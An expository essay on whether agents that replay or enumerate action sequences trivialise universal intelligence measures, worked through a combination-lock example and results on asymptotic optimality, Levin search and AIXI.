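# Whether universal intelligence measures are trivialised by agents that memorise winning strategies in deterministic environments

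## Universal intelligence measures and the objection from replay and search

A universal intelligence measure is a mathematical score for how well an agent does across a very large class of tasks. The agent may be a program, an animal or a person, and only its behaviour counts. The best-known such measure comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they distilled psychologists' definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turned it into a formula.

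Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that a computer could earn a respectable IQ score with special routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and still be nearly useless at anything else. A test that ranges over every task a computer can simulate should exclude such programs.

According to the objection from replay and search, a universal intelligence measure fails to measure intelligence if a crude program can earn a top score. When an environment always responds the same way to the same moves, such a program can try one sequence of moves after another until one wins, then repeat that sequence forever. This method is not specific to IQ questions or to any other kind of task.

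### Agents and environments

Legg and Hutter treat every task as a repeated exchange of signals. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. The reward takes the place of instructions, just as a trainer who can't explain a trick to a dog can give it treats at the right moments and let it work out what earns them.

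Their first example is the Two Coins Game. The player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the result is the observation and the dollar is the reward.

The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and an agent is whatever carries out a policy. An environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward for every history and action. A policy is closed-loop if it responds to what it observes and open-loop if it doesn't. An open-loop policy can be the best one available. In the Two Coins Game, fair coins give one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. Observing the results helps only if the coins may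 be biased.

An environment is deterministic if the same actions always produce the same observations and rewards. A chess program that always meets the same moves with the same replies is deterministic, but the Two Coins Game is not. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a deterministic environment as a function from the history and the current action to the next observation and reward. It adds that past observations could be left out of the function's input because the actions already determine them. Replay works because an agent that repeats the same actions from the same starting point gets the same rewards, even if it ignores its observations.

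An environment is computable if some Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer, can compute it. Computable environments include both deterministic and random ones, because Legg and Hutter require only that the probabilities be computable. For example, a very short program can compute the probability of each result in an endless run of coin tosses, even though no program can print the results of a typical run. They use the class of all computable environments because any larger class would include environments without a finite description, which no computer could use in a test.

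### The formula

Legg and Hutter first score an agent in a single environment by its expected total reward over the whole interaction. They call this the value, written V(π, μ) for policy π in environment μ. An endless stream of rewards could add up to infinity, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One of their examples has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate, and the total stays within the limit because the available reward halves each cycle.

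Legg and Hutter then combine infinitely many such values. Infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite sum, so they give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a few lines of code can print it. A trillion digits from coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

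Every extra bit of K halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has about a millionth. The universal intelligence of a policy is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ with bounded total reward. V stands for the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal definition, and the sum stands for the "wide range of environments". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) has no counterpart in that sentence. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the rule that among explanations that fit the data one should prefer the simplest: a test should on average reward agents that follow the rule. Not everyone accepts this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same definition as its starting point and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

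The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1, and they fall very fast as complexity rises. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the rest determine nearly the whole score. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at championship level, would get a very low Υ because it has a high value in one environment of modest weight and low values nearly everywhere else. The exact figures depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine used to measure program length.

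*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an agent that weights each computable environment consistent with its history by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI attains the maximum Υ when both are defined with the same reference machine, but no computer can run it because no program can compute K.

### The two trivial agents

A replay agent outputs a stored sequence of actions and ignores what it observes. An enumerating agent tries sequences or strategies in a fixed order until one wins, then keeps repeating it. It needs an environment that can be reset to the same starting state. The stretch between two resets is an episode.

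In *Formal Definition of AI* (2005), Dimiter Dobrev uses the enumerating agent as an objection to his own definition. He had proposed to call a program intelligent if it copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world. To make this precise, he described a world as an endless series of games, each shorter than 1,000 steps and ending in victory, loss or draw. After each game, the world behaves as it did at the start. He measured a program's success by its share of victories in the limit, counting a draw as half a victory.

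Two programs then met the definition. The first plays at random until it wins, then repeats that game forever. The second tries every possible strategy in order and repeats the first one that wins, or one that draws if none wins. Since the games have a maximum length, the list of strategies is finite, so the second program is perfect in every such world. Dobrev found it suspicious that something so simple met the definition, and changed the definition.

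Dobrev first added chance to the worlds. This stopped plain repetition from working, but a somewhat larger program could still gather statistics on how the world responds, use them to plan, and come arbitrarily close to the best possible success. He still objected to the time required. He asked how long a player moving at random would need to beat a deterministic chess opponent by accident. With only two actions per step and games of 999 steps, there are more than 10^300 sequences to try, and a score taken in the limit ignores all the losses along the way. He therefore limited the agent's life to 100 games and restricted the worlds to those that small Turing machines can generate.

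A replay agent avoids the search, but someone else must supply the sequence. Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, calls programs made for a known set of test worlds "cramming" programs and compares them to students who have memorised every exam topic. Such a program can be short if there are few worlds, but it must store more as their number grows, and eventually a program that learns is shorter. The enumerating agent stays short however many worlds there are, but it makes failed attempts before it succeeds.

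### The objection step by step

Against a measure such as Υ, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some environments are deterministic.
2. In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that has won once will win again.
3. A short program can find a winning sequence by trying them all.
4. So a short program scores as well as any agent can.
5. So the measure does not track intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's class of environments includes deterministic ones, but even in these, a winning sequence of actions is guaranteed to win again only from the same starting state. Without a reset, the second attempt begins where the first ended, and the old sequence may fail there.

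A program that tries every sequence of actions needs more than a reset. Episodes must end, or the program will never reach the second sequence on its list. The reward must show when an attempt has won. There must also be no traps, states from which lost reward can never be recovered, because a program that tries every sequence will eventually enter one. Dobrev built his worlds to meet all these conditions, and the perfection of his second program depends on them.

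Hutter describes a calculation similar to the enumerating agent's search. If the environment is deterministic and known, and the agent's lifetime is finite, one can find the best policy by checking every possible behaviour in advance. Hutter finds this unremarkable, saying that the assumption of a known deterministic environment "has trivialized everything". The calculation is done before the first move, so it loses no reward. The enumerating agent does not know its environment, so it has to carry out the same search during live play, where each failure affects its actual reward.

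Success in some environments also does not show that the program scores as well as any agent can. Υ is a weighted sum over all computable environments, so a perfect record in the deterministic ones with resets would show this only if those environments carry nearly all the weight, or if the program does equally well in the rest.

The word "short" needs some care too. K in the formula is the complexity of the environment. Υ charges nothing for the length of the agent's own program or for its computing time, so brevity earns the trivial agents no points. It matters to the last step of the argument, where the reader is supposed to look at a few lines of code with a top score and refuse to call them intelligent. (Critics bring a similar complaint against measures of optimisation power, on which exhaustive search gets full marks.)

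### Three meanings of "scores optimally"

Whether the enumerating agent does as well as any other depends on how one adds up rewards over time. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle and keeps doing so. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on.

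Long-run average reward is the limit of reward per cycle as the number of cycles grows. By this standard the explorer scores 1.0 and the steady agent 0.9, and the scores would be the same if the exploration had lasted 10^300 cycles. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, warns that indifference to timing can be catastrophic when an agent's lifespan is infinite. In his example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward is slightly larger the longer it waits. An agent with a finite lifespan waits until its last cycle, but an agent with an infinite lifespan keeps waiting and never collects the reward.

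Discounted total reward gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, usually by multiplying each reward by a factor γ below 1 for every cycle of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away counts for about 0.6 per cent as much as an immediate one. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 scores 1, the steady agent scores 0.9 and the explorer about 0.21.

Υ caps total reward but has no discount factor, so the penalty for delay depends on the environment. In the up-and-down environment, an agent that misses the first ten rewards loses all but a thousandth of the total available. Another environment under the same cap might give a single reward of 1 at the first win, however late it comes, so a slow searcher would lose nothing.

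Reward on first contact is what an agent earns in its first episode. The two trivial agents differ on this measure. The enumerating agent plays the first sequence on its list and wins only by luck, whereas a replay agent can play perfectly if someone has already found and stored the right sequence.

The inventors of these measures disagree about what counts as intelligence. Legg and Hutter attribute immediate success to experience, and concede that success in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. For them, intelligence means learning as quickly as the problem allows. Dobrev objected in 2013 that their scoring gives the most weight to the beginning of an agent's life, whereas he thinks what matters is how the agent does once it has been trained. But he concedes in the same paper that a robot that needs a thousand years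 to learn to sweep the floor would be useless, even though it would pass a test with an infinite life.

Dobrev (2022), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, ranks lives first by long-run success and breaks ties by comparing their rewards step by step from the beginning. Under this rule, an enumerating agent can tie with a fast learner on long-run success and then lose at the first step where the fast learner earned more.

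## A repeated combination lock

The objection is easiest to check on a small numerical example. An agent faces a lock with two keys, 0 and 1, and a ten-digit code. In each episode it makes ten key presses, and at the end it receives a reward of 1 if they match the code and 0 otherwise. The lock then resets for the next episode, with the same code. A lamp lights when the agent presses 1 and stays dark when it presses 0, which gives the agent something to observe but no information about the code.

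### Why determinism matters

A policy must specify a key press for every possible history. It needs a first press, a second press for each of the two things the lamp might do, a third press for each of four histories, and so on up to 512 histories before the tenth press. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 choices between two keys, so there are 2^1023 deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) gives the general formula for the number of policies with A actions, B observations and k steps, which is A raised to the power (B^k − 1)/(B − 1).

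The agent faces only ten of those 1,023 choices. The first press determines what the lamp does, the policy's response to the lamp determines the second press, and so on. The other 1,013 choices don't affect the result, so every policy gives the same result as one of 2^10 = 1,024 fixed sequences of presses. A person could try all of these in an afternoon, whereas no computer could go through 2^1023 policies.

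This works for one deterministic environment at a time. If the lamp behaved differently, the same policy could produce a different sequence, so a policy that does well in many environments need not be equivalent to any single sequence.

One random event is enough to make observation valuable. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A fixed plan that starts with up earns 15 on average, and one that starts with down earns 20. An agent that goes up, observes which place it has reached and chooses its second move accordingly earns 30 every time.

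### What the enumerating agent scores

Suppose all N = 1,024 codes are equally likely. The enumerating agent tries them in numerical order and keeps the one that wins. If the right code is in place J on its list, the agent fails J − 1 times and wins every episode after that. On average it fails (N − 1)/2 = 511.5 times. Over T episodes, where T is at least N, its expected average reward is

1 − (N − 1)/(2T).

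The agent's average score is about 0.50 for 1,024 episodes and 0.995 for 100,000, and it approaches 1 as T grows. If T is smaller than N, the average is (T + 1)/(2N). In a life of 100 episodes, the limit Dobrev eventually chose, the agent scores about 0.05.

Discounting gives a different picture. Let each episode count γ times as much as the one before, on a scale where winning every episode scores 1. An agent that first wins in episode J then scores γ^(J−1), and the average over all codes is

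(1 − γ^N)/(N(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 this is about 0.098, and with γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.951. The same agent faces the same lock in both cases, so the difference comes only from the weight on later episodes.

No agent can do better on average. A failed attempt rules out one code and leaves the rest equally likely, so a cleverer agent could only try the codes in a different order, and every order is equally good. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) discusses the general result, a "no free lunch" theorem. If a set of equally likely problems stays the same when the possible answers are shuffled, all search methods that never repeat an attempt perform equally well on average. The 1,024 possible locks form such a set. The enumerating agent's high score is therefore not a defect in the measure here, because an ideal agent would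 do the same thing and get the same score.

The tie depends on the codes being equally likely. If simple codes such as 0000000000 were more common, an agent that tried them first would do better. Everitt and colleagues prove that weighting problems by 2^(−K) gives some search methods an advantage. They also prove that, under weak assumptions, no computable method can do much better than random search even with this weighting.

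Hutter uses a similar example to study the worst case. One of N answers is correct, and whatever order an agent tries them in, some answer comes last, so in at least one environment the agent makes at least N − 1 errors. N is roughly 2^K, where K is the complexity of that environment, so a guarantee based on complexity alone would have to allow about 2^K errors. Hutter concludes that there are no interesting guarantees of this kind for deterministic environments.

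Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, do worse than enumeration on a lock. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring and updates the estimates from experience. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the combination lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons. It notes that if the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent happens to make all the right choices in one episode. On the ten-digit lock, an agent that presses keys at random until then needs 1,024 episodes on average for its first win. The enumerating agent needs an average of 512.5, because it never tries the same code twice.

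An agent that tries whole codes in order no longer ties with the ideal agent once the lock gives partial clues. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a version in which a wrong press leads straight to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Blind guessing still takes on the order of 2^H episodes for a lock with H presses, but a method that explores strategically and can see where it is needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H. If there are two keys and pressing 0 leads to a dead end, that digit must be 1, so each failure reveals a digit. With ten presses, an agent that uses this fails five times on average and ten times at most. Over 1,024 episodes it scores about 0.995, against 0.50 for the agent that tries whole codes in order.

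### Four changes to the lock

Four agents are worth comparing on harder versions of the lock. The replay agent has a stored code, supplied by someone else, that is correct in the first episode. The sequence enumerator is the agent from the calculation above. The program enumerator tries short programs, which may respond to observations, instead of fixed codes. It gives each program one episode and keeps using it for as long as the program wins. The reader enters whatever code it sees on a screen.

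Suppose first that a screen shows the code at the start of every episode. An agent that reads the screen wins from the first episode. The sequence enumerator ignores the screen and scores the same as before. Both agents have the same long-run average of 1, but with γ = 0.99 the agent that reads the screen scores 1 and the sequence enumerator scores 0.098.

The program enumerator falls between them. "Copy what is shown" is a very short program. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, considers a task in which the right action always matches the latest observation, and expects the copying program to be shorter than one that searches through all programs. If copying is 50th on the enumerator's list and nothing before it opens the lock, the agent fails 49 times and scores 0.95 over 1,024 episodes, or 0.61 with γ = 0.99. From the 50th episode on, it follows the same closed-loop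 policy as the reader, although it found that policy by blind search.

Adding an alarm that ends all future reward after one wrong code keeps the lock deterministic but introduces a trap. Without the screen, every agent that doesn't already know the code has one chance in 1,024, so the best possible expected score is about 0.001 and the enumerators again tie with the ideal agent. With the screen, the reader scores 1 while both enumerators stay near 0.001, because they search by trial and error.

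Hutter describes an even simpler trap with two possible first actions. One leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both, however intelligent it is. The computable environments that Υ sums over include traps like these.

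In the next version, the lock has no alarm, and the code on the screen changes after every episode according to a fixed pseudo-random rule, a calculation whose results look random. The lock is still deterministic, since the same presses from the first episode onwards always produce the same screens and rewards, but it no longer returns to the same starting state. The replay agent wins the first episode and only about one in 1,024 after that. The sequence enumerator eventually wins by luck, keeps that code and loses the next episode. The program enumerator can still find the copying program and win from then on.

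On the repeated lock, it matters whether the program enumerator keeps a winning program forever or only until it fails. A program that always enters the same code may win once by luck, and an agent that kept its first winner forever would be stuck with it. The two rules are equivalent on the original lock.

Replay could still work on the changing lock if someone stored the whole lifetime in advance, which for 1,024 episodes means 10,240 presses. The sequence enumerator could not find them by trial and error, because there are 2^10240 possible sequences and the lock never goes back to the beginning for a second attempt. A shorter program that contains the pseudo-random rule can calculate every code without looking at the screen, so an open-loop policy can be perfect even here. Only truly random codes rule this out. For a similar reason, Hernández-Orallo recommends random tasks with several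 attempts, so that repetition lets the agent learn and random variation requires something other than rote learning.

The last change is to make the keys unreliable. The code is fixed again, but each press now has a 5 per cent chance of entering the other digit, and the agent can't undo it. Pressing the right code then wins in 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, of episodes. No policy can do better, because an agent that sees a press go wrong can't correct it, so replaying the right code is still optimal.

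Finding the code does become harder, because the sequence enumerator has a 40 per cent chance of failing when it tries the right code, and a code with one wrong digit wins about 3 per cent of the time. An agent that cycles through the codes and keeps the first winner forever will settle on a wrong code in roughly a third of cases. Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to test each candidate repeatedly, until its average is sufficiently likely to be close to the best achievable.

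Replay itself falls behind when the agent can correct errors. Suppose that a misfire enters nothing, the lamp lights whenever a digit goes in, and the episode continues until the lock has ten digits. An agent that repeats each press until the lamp lights wins every time. The replay agent takes no notice of the lamp, so after one missing digit all its later digits are a place too early, and it wins only a little over 60 per cent of episodes. (Researchers have introduced a comparable disturbance into Atari games by repeating actions at random.)

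*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) reports an experiment with the same kind of contrast. Its agents moved around a grid in which the environment pushed them in a random direction after every step. In the largest grid, which had four rooms, agents that observed their position along the way could reliably reach about 46 different places, compared with about five for agents that did not. In the smallest open grid, the figures were about six and three.

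The table gives the long-run average rewards. The last column is for the version in which a misfire enters nothing. It assumes that the reader also watches the lamp and that the enumerators test each candidate often enough.

| Agent | Original lock | Code on screen | Code on screen, with alarm | Code on screen, changing | Code on screen, keys misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | about 0.6 |
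| Sequence enumerator | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0.6 |
| Program enumerator | 1 | 1 | about 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader | nothing to read | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first four locks in the table are all deterministic, but the sequence enumerator scores 1 on two of them and almost 0 on the other two. Determinism alone is therefore not enough for it to score well, because the changing code takes away the reset and the alarm adds a trap.

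### Levin search and the cost of trying everything

The search also has to be short compared with the agent's lifetime. With a code of 20 digits instead of ten, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and the sequence enumerator's score over 100,000 episodes drops from 0.995 to about 0.05. If the code is on the screen, the program enumerator still fails 49 times and scores 0.9995, because the instruction to copy the code is the same length for 20 digits as for ten. When a short strategy exists, searching through strategies can take far fewer attempts than searching through sequences.

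Trying every program is harder than trying every code, because some programs run for a very long time or never stop. An agent that waited for each one to finish might never reach the next. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, solves this by dividing the time among the programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both at half speed, and you will need at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin search extends this to all programs by giving each program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time.

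The search can proceed in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length l up to i bits for at most 2^(i−l) steps, including the steps needed to check the result. A program of 8 bits that needs 1,024 steps succeeds in phase 18, because 2^(18−8) = 1,024. A program of 12 bits that needs only 16 steps succeeds in phase 16, so the search finds the longer but faster program first. The order depends on length plus the logarithm of running time, a quantity called Kt. One extra bit of length delays a program as much as doubling its running time does.

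Hernández-Orallo gives the standard bound on the total work. If the successful program has length l and needs t steps to run and check, the search takes at most 2^(k+1) steps, where k = l + log₂ t. For the 12-bit program, the bound is 131,072 steps.

The bound is 2^(l+1) times the running time of the successful program. This factor is the same for easy and hard instances of a problem, but it is about 2.5 × 10^30 for a program of only 100 bits. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies the factor's size as the method's practical limitation. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* adds that the method is effective only if checking an answer is fast.

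On the lock, checking also reduces the agent's reward. Levin search counts computing steps, but an agent that can test a program only by entering a code uses up an episode for each test, and with the alarm it gets only one test.

A related method, Levin tree search, shows how much knowledge can shorten a search. It searches through sequences of moves in a known deterministic problem, guided by a policy that assigns a probability to each move. It considers sequences in increasing order of d/π, where d is the number of moves and π is the probability of the whole sequence. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) states that the method expands at most 1 + d/π positions before reaching a given solution. For the ten-digit lock with no information, π is 1/1,024 and the bound is 10,241. If a policy gave each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the bound would be below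 30.

Ten random digits with no clues give a program nothing to learn such a policy from, but puzzles do. Orseau and colleagues trained policies on puzzles that their program had already solved. The program then solved random Rubik's cubes with a few hundred expansions, where earlier machine-learning methods had needed hundreds of thousands. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to language models, with reasoning steps as the moves. All these programs enumerate possibilities, but most of their success comes from the order in which they try them.

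With unlimited attempts, even the order of the attempts stops mattering. Hernández-Orallo points out that a program can then count as an acceptable and even efficient solution if it enumerates all programs, tests each as often as necessary and uses the best.

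## Agents that learn to be optimal in the limit

The objection from replay and search is strongest against a measure that depends only on how an agent eventually behaves. On the repeated lock, the enumerating agent has a long-run average of 1 however many codes it tries first. Lattimore and Hutter applied two standards of this kind to the class of all deterministic computable environments. They assumed no resets, so an agent has one endless run and may never see the same situation twice.

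### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

At every point in the agent's life, both standards compare the discounted future reward that its own policy will earn with what the best policy for that environment would earn from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter rescale both values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1 at any age. Without this rescaling, future rewards would count for less and less as time went on, and the difference between the two values would shrink to zero for every agent.

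An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class:

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the history up to cycle t, V^π is the value of the agent's policy and V* is the best possible value. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of all the gaps up to cycle t shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

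*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference between the two with an example. One lever always gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the agent pulls the worse lever only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its mistakes become so rare, with only 20 in the first million cycles, that the average gap shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.9, however, the gap returns to at least 0.1 at every mistake, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

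Neither standard penalises an agent for what it has already lost. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. On the lock with the alarm, the sequence enumerator almost certainly sets off the alarm with its first code, and from then on it is optimal by both standards. Its long-run average reward on that lock is about 0.001, so these standards are even more lenient than average reward.

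### Acting on the first hypothesis that fits

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for the usual kind of discounting, with a fixed factor γ. It works as follows.

1. Put all deterministic computable environments in a list.
2. In each cycle, cross out every environment that would have responded differently to the actions so far.
3. Take the best action for the first environment left on the list.
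4. In cycle k, with probability 1/k, start a burst of exploration that lasts about log k cycles, and choose every action in it by tossing a coin.

The exploration bursts become longer but much rarer. With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million cycles and spends roughly 100 of those cycles exploring.

This agent enumerates explanations of its environment, whereas the agent on the lock enumerated sequences of key presses. It needs no reset, because it can test an explanation against anything that happens.

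The true environment is somewhere on the list and the agent never crosses it out, so the agent can change its hypothesis only finitely many times before it settles on one. If relying on that hypothesis kept losing the agent a substantial amount of reward on average, infinitely many bursts would begin at moments when a better course of action was available. Each burst would have some fixed chance of following that course by luck for long enough to expose the mistake (one in 1,024 if this took ten choices between two actions). Over infinitely many bursts, one would succeed with probability 1, and the agent would cross out the hypothesis it had supposedly settled on. The actions the agent chooses using its final hypothesis must therefore be close to optimal on average, even if the hypothesis is false.

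Without exploration, the agent can get stuck. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list is that pressing up always gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing down gives nothing. In the real environment, pressing down ten times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. An agent that never explores presses up forever, and every reward it receives agrees with its hypothesis. Occasional single presses of down would not help, because unlocking the reward takes ten in a row. Other environments require 20 or 1,000, so the agent's bursts of exploration have to keep getting longer.

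### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

AIXI's simplicity weights are its prior, the probability it gives each environment before its first action. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. He proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, or even in the class of deterministic ones. The key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

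Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how this can happen. Six positions form a line, and the agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. Each cycle in one of the four middle positions gives a reward of −1. The right end gives a reward of either 1 or −1 per cycle, and the agent doesn't know which.

Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and γ = 0.9. If the right end gives a reward, walking there gains the agent about 3.1 in total discounted reward. If it doesn't, the agent has to walk back, and it loses about 6.1 over the whole trip. The average is −1.5, so the agent stays where it is. It learns nothing there, so it repeats the same calculation in every later cycle and never moves. If the right end does give a reward, the agent's discounted future reward never approaches the optimum.

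Staying put is still the best choice given the agent's prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains more generally that AIXI has the highest expected reward under its prior, but not in every environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says AIXI fails to converge because of badly chosen priors, and suggests additional exploration as a remedy. Lattimore and Hutter also expect that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in bursts, as their own agent does.

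### What no agent can do

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no agent can be strongly optimal in the deterministic class, for any computable discounting. In an environment where up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing down for long stretches, because each stretch would again pull its value well below the optimum. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough stretch of down unlocks a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

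The proof requires a definite time after which the long stretches stop, and an agent that makes random choices need not have one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided it doesn't keep becoming more farsighted over time. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it decides at every step whether to continue. If an agent instead committed to exploring for many steps, its value would drop each time it did so, which is why Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in bursts, is only weakly optimal.

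Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal in the full class of deterministic environments. An environment can contain a copy of the program, use it to calculate the program's next action, and give a reward of 1 only for a different action. The program then never receives a reward, although another policy could receive 1 in every cycle.

They left open whether a program that tosses coins could succeed, but thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment rules this out. If there are two possible actions, the environment can calculate how likely the program is to take each one and reward only the less likely. The program then gets, on average, no more than about half of the available reward.

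The successful agents avoid this problem because they are not programs. Listing exactly the computable environments requires knowing which programs always produce an answer, and no program can decide that in general. Lattimore and Hutter's agent therefore has a short description, but no computer can run it. AIXI is uncomputable in a stronger sense. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that even a program allowed to revise its answers indefinitely would not always settle on AIXI's actions, although such a program exists for a version whose expected reward is within a small margin of AIXI's.

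Whether an agent can be weakly optimal also depends on how far ahead it looks. With γ = 0.99, half the remaining weight on rewards always falls on the next 69 cycles. If cycle k instead has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half the remaining weight falls on the next t cycles for an agent of age t. Ruling out a worthwhile reward may then require exploring for as long as the agent has already run, and repeated exploration on that scale keeps the average gap from shrinking to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights. They add that their positive result also fails if Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward replaces discounting.

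### Optimism and the number of mistakes

The task is easier if the agent knows that its environment is on a finite list. Sunehag and Hutter describe an optimistic agent for finite classes of deterministic environments. It picks the hypothesis under which it could earn the most reward, follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, and then picks again from the hypotheses that remain.

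Suppose there are three levers with fixed payments and three hypotheses about them.

| Hypothesis | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 (true) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The agent starts with hypothesis 1, because it predicts a reward of 1.0. The agent pulls lever B, receives 0.2 and rejects the hypothesis. Hypothesis 2 now predicts the highest reward, so the agent pulls lever C, receives 0.3 and rejects that hypothesis too. From then on it pulls lever A, which is the best choice.

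The agent may never rule out some false hypotheses, but these don't stop it from acting optimally. If nothing ever contradicts its current hypothesis, the agent receives the reward that hypothesis predicts. No other remaining hypothesis predicts a higher reward, and the true one is among them, so the agent is already doing as well as possible.

Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of cycles in which the agent's value is more than ε below the best. For m environments, there are at most

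(m − 1) · (−log(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ)

such cycles, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum value, each contradicted hypothesis accounts for at most 23 of them.

On the ten-digit lock, all 1,024 hypotheses predict the same reward. The optimistic agent picks one, enters its code and discards the hypothesis if the code fails. This agent is the sequence enumerator, and it meets at most 1,023 contradictions.

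The bound can be much smaller when environments share parts, which Sunehag and Hutter call laws. Ten fixed features that can each be 0 or 1 make 1,024 possible environments, but 20 laws, two for each feature, can describe them all. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that includes that law. The bound then allows for ten contradictions instead of 1,023, the same worst case as on the lock with dead ends.

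Optimism also makes exploration more selective. If one option will return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an optimistic agent never tries the first, even though it knows less about that option. On the six-position line, it walks to the right end because there might be a reward there. If there isn't, it walks back and doesn't try again.

### Thompson sampling and recovery from mistakes

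When an environment involves chance, one surprising result rarely rules out a hypothesis. An agent using Thompson sampling instead keeps a probability for every hypothesis. It draws one at random according to these probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis long enough to cover most of the discounted future, then updates the probabilities and draws again.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero for Thompson sampling in every environment of a countable class, such as all computable environments. The probability the agent assigns to the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps returning to that hypothesis, and it gradually rules out hypotheses that predict more reward than it can get. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, though, because it may never stop exploring in ways that lose reward, although it does so with decreasing probability.

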